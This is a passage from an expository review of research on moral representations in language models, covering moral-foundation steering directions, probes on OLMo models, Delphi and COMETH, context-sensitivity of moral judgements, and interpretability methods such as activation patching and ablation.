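Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active it is, and b is a constant vector. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained without moral labels. It has about 131,000 features, but only 64 are active for any token, which encourages each feature to represent something specific.

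Yu and colleagues took the ten features most similar to each foundation's direction at every fourth layer. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1 described what the passages had in common, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of its descriptions. Some features for care responded to graphic accounts of suffering, including an account of rabbits eaten alive by maggots, while others responded to advice on health and safety.

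Many of the features seem to represent topics rather than moral concerns. Those assigned to authority include features for organisational management and for job titles containing the word "assistant", and one assigned to fairness responds to the quality of scientific studies. A feature's similarity to a foundation's direction is therefore weak evidence that the feature has moral content. The team found no feature it could confidently link to loyalty, and attributes this to the limited number of documents.

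### Steering the foundations

The team also steered the models along each direction while they answered a moral questionnaire. The added vector was up to 20% as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength and fell when the team steered in the opposite direction. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about 1.4, so the strongest steering raised the score by about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In that model, steering changed the care score most and the authority score least.

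A direction that made the model agree with every statement could also pass this test. A second experiment addresses that objection better. Yu and colleagues pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire about general values. This should increase support for universalism and benevolence but reduce it for tradition and conformity, a pattern that general agreement would not produce. Of 84 changes, 64 (76%) went the expected way, though the 84 are not independent because they include summary scores. The results varied by model, with every change as expected in three Qwen base models and none in the Mistral base model. Political self-description shifted as expected in only 4 of 14 models.

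Combining the ten autoencoder features closest to a foundation had a stronger effect than the full direction in 17 of 20 cases, but it sometimes did more damage to general ability. At the maximum strength in the main experiment, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the full direction. Across the 11 models tested with full directions, the largest loss was 2.25 points. One of those models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored only 26% without any steering, about what guessing gives with four options, so its result is a poor measure of the damage from steering. Both failures among the 70 combinations also came from this model, which suggests that this way of reading answers doesn't suit it.

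The best layer depends on the purpose:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of Reddit posts | Last layers | Last layers |
| Similarity to autoencoder features | Layer 15 | Layer 23 |
| Layer used for steering | 14 | 3 |

A researcher who wants a moral score should therefore choose the layer whose score best predicts human labels on texts that are not used in the final test.

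### Six probes on OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson examined whether a model has only one direction for moral content. If it did, probes for different foundations would have nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1. Cosines near 0 would mean the foundations share no component, and values in between would mean they are distinct but related.

The study used three base models from the research institute Ai2, whose OLMo models come with published training checkpoints. It trained a probe for each of the six foundations, including liberty, on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on 8 more. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between the six probe directions was 0.26 at the eighth layer, an angle of about 75 degrees. The cosines for individual pairs ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. A model with seven billion parameters gave similar results, as did a mixture-of-experts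 model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

As a control, the study trained six probes the same way on sentiment, formality of style, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. The mean cosine between their directions was 0.013, so the moral directions clearly share something that these do not. However, tense and topic have no obvious connection, whereas all six moral foundations concern how people treat one another. A fairer control would use six related categories, such as six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport. If their directions also had a mean cosine of about 0.26, as the moral directions did, the shared component would not be evidence that morality is special.

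This arrangement forms early in training. At the start, the mean cosine was 0.06 and the probes performed at chance. By the step 5,000 checkpoint, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and accuracy to 97%. The cosine then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the foundations became slightly more distinct, although accuracy hardly changed.

The small dataset limits these findings. A perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the moral sentences and their neutral counterparts, and any consistent difference in wording between the two could help the probes. Automated checks compared length and meaning and searched for keywords, but they can't rule out subtler differences.

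Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated part of the analysis with 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes. The cosines between foundations were again positive, but this check used a shared neutral baseline, which alone produces positive cosines. The directions from the vignettes agreed only weakly with those for the same foundations from the main dataset (cosines of 0.07 to 0.21), and some of that agreement may come from a component common to all moral text. To show that the care direction is specific to care, the study would need to find that the two care directions match each other better than either matches the loyalty directions.

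The probes transferred better to longer stories. For every foundation, they ranked a moral story above its neutral counterpart more than 95% of the time, but the authority and loyalty probes were close to chance when classifying each story separately. The directions still worked, so the problem was the thresholds learned from short sentences. CHARM's results on vignettes, described earlier, suggest the same problem.

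### Dilemmas as combinations of foundations

Many hard cases set one moral concern against another. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one about care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe for each kind of dilemma and measured how much of the probe's direction lies in the plane spanned by the directions of the two foundations involved.

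If foundations A and B are the first two axes, a dilemma direction of length 1 might be (0.3, 0.4, 0.866). Its share in their plane is the sum of the first two squares:

share = 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

The other 0.75 lies outside the plane. Since real foundation directions are not at right angles, the calculation first removes from B the part that lies along A and scales the rest to length 1. If B′ is the result and d is the dilemma direction, the share inside the plane is (d · A)² + (d · B′)².

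Averaged over the 15 kinds of dilemma, each at its best layer, the share was 0.118 for the plane of the foundations involved in the dilemma and 0.044 for the planes of foundations not involved. It would be about 0.001 for a random direction. The difference was still clear when averaged over all layers, which avoids picking the best one: 0.091 against 0.039. Dilemmas with a foundation in common were also more alike than those without one.

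These results are good evidence that dilemma directions contain some information about the foundations involved. Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that the remaining 88% encodes moral conflict itself, with neither side yet chosen. One argument for this is that both foundations contribute about equally to the part of the direction that lies in the plane. But a text that mentions two topics would give the same result without any representation of conflict.

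The large remainder also has simpler explanations. The dilemmas are stories, while the foundation sentences are short statements, and the study finds that this difference in style separates the two sets of directions. Noise also lowers the share, and each dilemma probe had just 16 training pairs. If a measured direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, only 0.8² = 0.64 of its squared length lies along the true direction. A better test of conflict would compare dilemmas with acts that violate two foundations at once. For example, a player who mocks an injured teammate is both cruel and disloyal, but an observer doesn't have to choose between care and loyalty.

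### The grouping that the theory predicts

In OLMo-2 1B at the eighth layer, directions within each of the theory's two groups, with liberty placed alongside care and fairness, were on average only slightly more alike than directions from different groups. The mean cosine was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them. The gap would be larger if the model organised morality into these two groups.

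Reblitz-Richardson tested this difference against every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions in total, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/10 = 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for this model were between 0.40 and 0.80, so the predicted grouping never ranked above fourth. These results are no evidence for the grouping, but they do not prove that it is absent.

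Yu and colleagues built directions between pairs of moral foundations and measured how well these separated Reddit posts. In 12 of 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions.

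The two papers agree on more than the absence of the predicted groups:

| Relation | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-2 1B, eighth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Very close in all 14 | Most similar pair (cosine 0.33) |
| Fairness | Closer to authority than to care in 12 | Closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26) |
| Sanctity | Far from the others in 12 | Second-lowest average cosine (0.24) |
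| Care | Relatively separate | Lowest average cosine (0.23) |

The differences between the cosines are small, but the agreement is notable because the studies used different models, texts and formulas. Subject matter may explain the agreement, since breaches of fairness, loyalty and authority often take place in schools, workplaces and teams, while many violations of care and sanctity involve bodies.

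Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that care and sanctity fell in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protection. But at the first, eighth and last layers, the cosine similarity between care and sanctity was below the average for all pairs. The clustering method may often have joined them because neither was close to anything else.

Neither result is strong evidence against the theory as an account of human morality. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the relations between foundations vary across societies, and they warn against treating their measurements as a test of human moral psychology.

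### Evidence of moral indifference

Li and colleagues started from prototype theory, which holds that people organise categories around central examples. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and hitting someone is a more typical case of harm than forgetting to call them. If a model's categories resembled people's, its vectors would clearly separate opposed categories such as care and harm, and would reflect how typical each example is. The team compared models with about 251,000 moral vectors it had built from Social Chemistry 101. The team reports that the models' vectors did neither, and that larger size, a different architecture and alignment training did not solve the problem.

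A probe can succeed where a comparison of whole vectors fails. Suppose that the first number in a vector represents topic and the second represents whether the act is good:

| Act | Vector |
|---|---|
| Comforts a patient | (5, 1) |
| Neglects a patient | (5, −1) |
| Repays a debt | (−5, 1) |
| Dodges a debt | (−5, −1) |

A probe that uses only the second number classifies all four acts correctly. But comforting and neglecting a patient have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while comforting a patient and repaying a debt have a cosine similarity of −0.92. Overall similarity therefore groups the acts by topic, even though the model's embeddings also encode the moral distinction.

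Reblitz-Richardson found this contrast within a single study. Probes identified the foundations almost perfectly, but grouping the moral sentences by overall similarity, without labels, produced groups that hardly matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The studies also tested different distinctions. Yu and colleagues used vignettes that describe violations, and Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones. Neither study built directions to separate care from harm, so models could still fail to separate opposites without contradicting either result. Neither study tested whether typical cases lie closer to the centre of a category. However, the claim that models "fail to represent" opposed categories is too strong if it means that the information is missing, because the good-minus-bad directions in the previous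 section predict human ratings.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, September 2026) uses more careful wording, which fits the results from probes much better. It describes the human category structure as "weakly preserved" and says that models "often" failed to distinguish opposed categories.

The arrangement of the vectors may matter in practice even when a probe can find the right direction. In the March paper, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rearrange moral features in Qwen3-8B, and the altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a test with adversarial prompts. In September, Li and colleagues trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human annotations. Ordinary training on responses taught the models the intended judgements but left the category structure largely unchanged and made the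 models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Training the vectors to match the human categories improved explicit judgements less but made the models consistently harder to mislead. This comparison is stronger evidence than the win rate because both methods used the same data. It supports the second method but doesn't show that poorly arranged categories caused the original weakness, since changing the hidden states directly may have helped in other ways.

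## Separating an action from its circumstances

A farmer who shoots a stranger may be a murderer or a father protecting his child. A single vector for the whole description mixes the shooting with the farmer's motive, his relationship to the people involved and the consequences. If the moral score read from the vector is −0.2, the act may be slightly bad, or it may be very bad with a good excuse. The score also doesn't show how the verdict would change if the farmer had a different motive.

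The same circumstance can count in favour of one act and against another. Lying to a friend is usually wrong and telling a friend the truth is usually right, but most people would reverse both verdicts if the listener were a murderer looking for his victim. Suppose that a sentence's vector is the sum of a vector for the act and a vector for the listener. A linear score then adds a number for the act (L for lying, T for telling the truth) to a number for the listener (F for the friend, M for the murderer). If positive scores mean right, the four verdicts require:

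L + F < 0 and T + M < 0

T + F > 0 and L + M > 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives L + T + F + M < 0, and adding the two in the second gives L + T + F + M > 0. These contradict each other, so no set of weights produces all four verdicts. A contextual model can avoid this problem because its hidden state for "lies" can depend on who is listening, but only if the model has learned how the lie and the listener combine.

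Researchers have tried three remedies: training a model on judgements of actions in many different contexts, building a system that handles the action and its context in separate steps, and changing one circumstance at a time to measure its effect.

### Delphi and the Norm Bank

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021 as a public website where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral judgement. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Delphi is a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5, trained first on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank. It classifies a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and adds a short comment, such as "it's rude". It generates the answer from the vectors of all the tokens, so it never has to compress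 the situation into one vector.

The Norm Bank combines four older datasets. About 1.5 million of its 1.7 million judgements come from Social Chemistry 101 and only 21,000 from ETHICS. The researchers paired many actions with situations or intentions so that Delphi could learn how context changes a judgement.

Human evaluators accepted 92.8% of Delphi's judgements on unseen Norm Bank examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on a huge number of answers in the same format. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt was enough to close about two thirds of its gap to Delphi.

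A comparison of two versions of Delphi is better evidence that varied contexts help. One version trained only on simple actions, such as "speaking", and reached 87.1%. The other trained on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", and reached 89.7% with a seventh as much training data.

The team also wrote 259 situations with contexts of varying complexity. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changed it to "it's okay", but adding "to please a child" did not. When context changed people's judgements, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change matched too. Matching the direction is easier, because a model can move the right way and still reach the wrong verdict.

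Delphi did worse when the context was an amount of money. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15 million "okay" and $15 billion "wasteful". It also had trouble with excuses for breaking the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry never does.

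Other failures involved a good purpose attached to a terrible act. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. An additive score would fail similarly, because it gives job creation the same credit whatever the act.

To reduce such errors, a hybrid version of Delphi judges the parts of a situation separately. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the program writes paraphrases and splits the event into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each piece, and hand-written rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", add further verdicts. The program then looks for contradictions and keeps the most consistent set of judgements. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions from the public website and lowered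 it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, but users can see which part of the situation produced the verdict.

### Criticisms of Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi judges situations "in a vacuum". A short text contains only the circumstances its author chose to mention, and nobody can list in advance which others matter. The paper cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they acted in virtual reality.

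Adding contexts to the training data answers only part of this objection. Delphi can respond to a stated reason for killing a bear, but if the text gives none, it still returns a verdict instead of a question about the reason.

Talat and colleagues also point out that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", but drinking it is unwise rather than unethical. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad scope of their data by citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. That research may justify including bad manners, but avoiding an allergen is neither a moral norm nor a social convention.

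Delphi's developers presented its output as a description of people's views, but Talat and colleagues argue that a system that labels acts right or wrong is inevitably prescriptive. They also reject averaging as a way to settle moral questions. The average of many guesses can come close to an ox's true weight, but the average moral view may simply be a common prejudice, such as hostility towards Roma people in much of Europe. Nobody is accountable for the result, since the crowd workers have no control over what the system does with their answers. They conclude that such models are unsafe "at any accuracy".

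Jiang and colleagues reply that publishing the judgements does not endorse them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They concede that its answers can be prejudiced. In a test with 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups, Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. Retraining it with corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the website reduced this to 0.7%. Jiang and colleagues take their general approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics has to work "from both ends", with principles and common judgements correcting each other.

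The preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) adds that Delphi improves on AI systems that are "fundamentally oblivious to human values". This is a reasonable defence of using Delphi as a safety filter, for example to stop a game-playing agent from choosing harmful actions, but a weaker defence of a website that gives verdicts to the public.

The criticisms are weaker if Delphi only predicts what a particular group would say, because that can be checked. But even then, the group is mostly white, educated Americans, and Delphi's accuracy on other cultures' norms is uneven. It correctly classified a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but misclassified eating with the left hand in India as "normal".

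### COMETH

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes COMETH, a system that identifies the action from the text and learns its contexts from people's reactions. The researchers created 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, joining an illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, were split into groups that each judged 50 scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support".

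For the scenario "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night", the shares of answers were 0.176 for blame, 0.235 for neutral and 0.588 for support, which correspond to three, four and ten people out of 17.

COMETH first prompts a language model for the main action, leaving out motives, targets and places. For the farmer, one of the answers is "to shoot". MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, turns this phrase into a vector. The K-means algorithm then sorts the vectors of all 300 scenarios into six groups. It places each vector in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

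The researchers compared these groups with the six intended actions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. With the best prompt for each language model, the index was between 0.79 and 0.90. Prompts that shortened the action too much did worse; one reduced a case of euthanasia to "administer".

Skipping the language model and embedding the full scenarios raised the index to 0.976. The scenarios had similar wording, so this may not hold for more varied texts. But the result shows that the action strongly dominates the whole-scenario vectors. Cases of euthanasia are grouped together whether people support or condemn them, so the vectors help identify the action but don't help judge it.

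In the next step, the system divides the scenarios for each action into contexts, using only people's answers. It compares the shares of answers for a new scenario with the average shares in each existing context, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. For the farmer and the context that he ended up in, whose shares are 0.081, 0.332 and 0.587, the divergence is:

0.176 × ln(0.176 / 0.081) + 0.235 × ln(0.235 / 0.332) + 0.588 × ln(0.588 / 0.587) ≈ 0.06

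This is below the threshold of 0.12, so the scenario fits the context. If no existing context is close enough, the system creates a new one. It also merges contexts that become very similar. The process produced four to six contexts per action.

The system therefore uses the embedding to identify the action and human judgements to separate its contexts. It puts two shootings in the same context because people reacted to them in the same way, even if the descriptions have little else in common.

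The weakness of this step is that each scenario has few judgements. With three possible answers and n people, chance alone produces an average divergence of roughly 1/n between a sample and the true shares. For 17 people that is 0.06, as large as the farmer's divergence. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements, for which the average is 0.001. Some of the contexts may therefore reflect who happened to answer, although merging probably removes some of this noise.

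### Predicting the context of a new scenario

A new scenario has no human judgements, so COMETH has to infer its context from the text. A language model reads the scenarios in each context and lists five short features that they share, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It then marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0) in every scenario. A small statistical model learns a weight for each feature and gives the new scenario a score for each context. COMETH then predicts the most common human answer in the highest-scoring context.

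The farmer's scores for the five contexts are 1.020, 0.437, −0.273, 0.740 and −1.685. The first context has the highest score, and its most common answer is "support", which matches the survey. COMETH converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives the first context 38% and the fourth 28%, so the decision was fairly close.

The reason for the prediction is less convincing. The sentence describes only a stranger walking toward a barn, but the language model marked "armed attacker" as present, which is the fact that would best excuse the shooting. In another scenario, a father steals food for his starving children, and the model marked the food as coming from neighbours, warehouses and a cafeteria, none of which the sentence mentions. Readers can spot these errors because the features are in plain words, but the errors make the explanations less trustworthy than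 they look.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority's answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly. The 30% figure seems to include replies in the wrong format as failures. The paper's appendix gives averages of 31% to 64% for direct prompting, and subtracting the badly formatted replies lowers the overall average to 30%. Llama-3.1-8B in particular often failed to answer with one of the three permitted words.

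Qwen3-Next-80B always used the right format, so its results allow a cleaner comparison. These are averages over all the prompts that the researchers tried:

| Action | Qwen, direct answer | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
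| All six actions | 45% | 59% |

The 14-point gain is substantial, but it comes entirely from three actions, and COMETH did worse on the other three. COMETH had also learned from survey answers to other scenarios with the same action, while the prompted model had seen none of those answers. A better baseline would always predict the most common answer for each action.

The test may also be too easy. When fitting the weights, the researchers held out two scenarios at a time, but the language model appears to have had access to all the scenarios when it selected the features. Some features, such as "fruit from stall", describe little more than a single scenario.

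The choice of features strongly affects agreement. With features the researchers wrote themselves, agreement rose to 94% for illegal protest and 90% for euthanasia but was only 44% for killing to protect. COMETH is best suited to a small set of actions that people have already judged in many contexts. Delphi accepts any sentence, but it needs far more training data and gives no separate account of the circumstances unless a system like the hybrid version is added.

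### Changing one circumstance at a time

Neither system measures how much a single circumstance changes a judgement. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, do this with Contextual MoralChoice. They started from MoralChoice, a dataset from 2023 that COMETH's scenarios also drew on. Its ambiguous part contains 680 dilemmas built around Gert's ten rules, each with two possible actions. Sauter and Schirmer kept only dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks the rule. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The final set has 302 dilemmas, 108 of which come with all three variations:

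| Version | A hostage dilemma |
|---|---|
| Base | A gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them |
| Consequences | Adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotion | Adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help on a recording |
| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" |

The two actions, killing the leader and refusing to kill him, stay the same across versions. This gives much more control than rewriting a whole story to sound sympathetic or condemning, but the versions do not always isolate one circumstance. In the hostage dilemma, preventing further crimes is a benefit that the base version does not include. A complete test would also add irrelevant details of the same length.

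The main measure is the contextual preference shift, the change in the probability p of choosing the action that breaks the rule:

shift = p(changed version) − p(base version)

If a model chooses to kill the leader 20% of the time in the base version and 32% of the time when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.32 − 0.20 = +0.12. Both figures are below 50%, so the model's preferred action has not changed. A shift from 45% to 57% is the same size but reverses the decision. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report the share of reversals separately.

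The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each one about every version 60 times, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the two actions. In the base versions, 19 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking it when a circumstance was added, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15. Models that were less likely to break rules in the base versions shifted about as much as the others, so strict behaviour in a standard test does not mean that a model will follow the rule in a persuasive context.

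The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma. They chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the base versions. The table compares their average shifts with those of the models, grouped by developer. The models' figures come from the 108 dilemmas with all three variations.

| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
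| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Meta | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Mistral | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

People's judgments shifted most when the victim was someone close to them, while most models' judgments shifted most when the text stated the consequences. The result for the models is fairly consistent. The order for people is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.04 to 0.13 for consequences and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships). Participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have strengthened the effects of emotion and family ties. Most of them were Europeans under 35.

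Some of the clearest differences between people and models appeared in dilemmas with an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three circumstances made people much more willing to disobey but hardly affected the models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions may be the cause.

### Agreement on judgements and agreement on shifts

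Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model that agrees with people on the base versions does not necessarily respond to circumstances as people do. They measured the second kind of agreement by checking whether the dilemmas that produced large shifts in people also did so in the model. A few examples show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Agreement on base versions | Correlation of shifts: consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
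|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the base versions but followed their shifts better than GPT-4.1 did for two of the three circumstances. There are large exceptions like this, but models that agree with people on the base versions tend to respond to circumstances in a more human way. Across the 22 models, agreement on the base versions has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of each model's three correlations. The paper therefore goes too far in calling the two kinds of agreement "largely detached".

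The data are too noisy for a stronger conclusion. If the 132 participants split evenly, about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma. The standard error of the human shift in one dilemma is then around 0.12, as large as the average shift. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only 6 of the 66 correlations do. A larger survey could show whether the models respond differently from people or whether the human measurements are too imprecise to tell.

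### A direction for each circumstance

The pairs of scenarios also make it possible to look for a circumstance inside the model. Sauter and Schirmer took hidden states from the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state h(x) for the base version from the hidden state h(x′) for the changed version. This cancels what the two versions share, including the action, and leaves mainly the effect of the added circumstance. They then averaged the differences:

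d = Σ w_i (h(x′_i) − h(x_i)) / Σ w_i

The weight w_i is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule in pair i, or zero if the probability fell. The average therefore depends most on the dilemmas in which the circumstance made the model more likely to break the rule.

Steering along these directions changed the model's sensitivity to context in 32 dilemmas not used to compute them. For consequences, a line fitted to the results gives an average shift of 0.09 without steering, 0.20 at the strongest positive setting and −0.02 at the strongest negative one. Steering also worked for emotion and relationships, and it lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points. Telling the model in its prompt to pay more attention to a circumstance had less effect than the strongest steering. Telling it to ignore a circumstance worked better than steering for consequences,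 but not for emotion or relationships.

The experiment shows that these directions can affect the model's choices, but not that each one represents a single circumstance. The weights are larger for pairs in which the model became more willing to break the rule, so all three directions may partly encode that willingness. A good test is to steer against the relationship direction and check whether the model still responds to emotion and consequences as before.

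The differences also varied widely between dilemmas. With the question format that worked best for steering, the average cosine similarity between two differences was about 0.20 for consequences and for emotion, and 0.13 for relationships. These figures would be close to 1 if a circumstance added the same vector to every scenario. Making the victim a family member therefore changes the hidden state in a way that depends heavily on the rest of the situation, and one average direction captures only a small part of the change.

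## Testing whether the model uses the context it encodes

Llama's hidden state changes when the hostages in a dilemma are family members, but the later layers may not use that change. Researchers test whether they do by replacing or removing part of the encoded information while the model processes a text, then checking whether the answer changes.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the description sympathizes with the person who acts and −1 if it condemns them. The model's answer depends only on the second number. A probe can read the framing perfectly from the first number, but changing that number never changes the answer.

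Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found this pattern in Pythia language models of different sizes at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target information early in training, but in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had practically no effect.

A model can also use information that probes read poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for the objects influenced the model's count, even though probes read the count poorly from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the vectors at the same positions, but those vectors no longer influenced the answer.

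A probe can also succeed partly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced a control that gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case with 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. The 5.6-point difference is more informative about the model than the 97.5% accuracy.

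### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The two texts should differ only in the detail of interest, such as whether the stranger is aiming or waving at the farmer's child. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for the farmer:

1. Run the model on the "aiming" text, ask whether the shooting was justified, and save the hidden states.
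2. Run it on the "waving" text with the same question.
3. Run the "waving" text again, but at one layer and token, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answers.

The usual score is the gap between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. These raw scores are called logits. If "clean" is the gap for the text that supplies the hidden state, "corrupt" the gap for the text that receives it, and "patched" the gap after the replacement, the recovery is:

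R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the gap is 3 for aiming, −5 for waving and 1 after patching, R is (1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.75, so the patch recovers three quarters of the difference. If the two texts get nearly the same answer, the denominator is close to zero and R becomes meaningless.

Copying a hidden state from "aiming" to "waving" tests whether it is sufficient to produce the excuse, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ if, for example, the model excuses the shooting only when one component encodes a threat and another encodes a child. Restoring either component alone then doesn't produce the excuse, but disrupting either one removes it.

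A high R does not show which information mattered, because the patch carries over everything in the hidden state. In the last layer, the final token's hidden state completely determines the answer, so patching it always gives an R of 1. A useful control is to patch in a hidden state from an unrelated text with the same framing as the receiving text. If the answer changes just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the hidden state. When researchers patch only one direction, they should also patch random directions by the same amount. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and of the second text can also change the conclusions.

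### Ablation

Ablation removes information instead of exchanging it. A researcher can set part of a hidden state to zero or, better, to its average over many texts, since zero may be a value that the model never encounters. To remove a single direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts the hidden state's projection on it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT in this way. They trained a probe to find a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always giving the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word:

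| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right before | Words right after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The random control matters most in the first row, because removing 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions lowers accuracy a lot whichever ones they are. Only the further drop from 56.5% to 12.3% suggests that BERT uses parts of speech. Its predictions did not depend on the phrase starts, although a probe could find them.

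That last result applies to text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A model can therefore use information in one task that it doesn't use in another.

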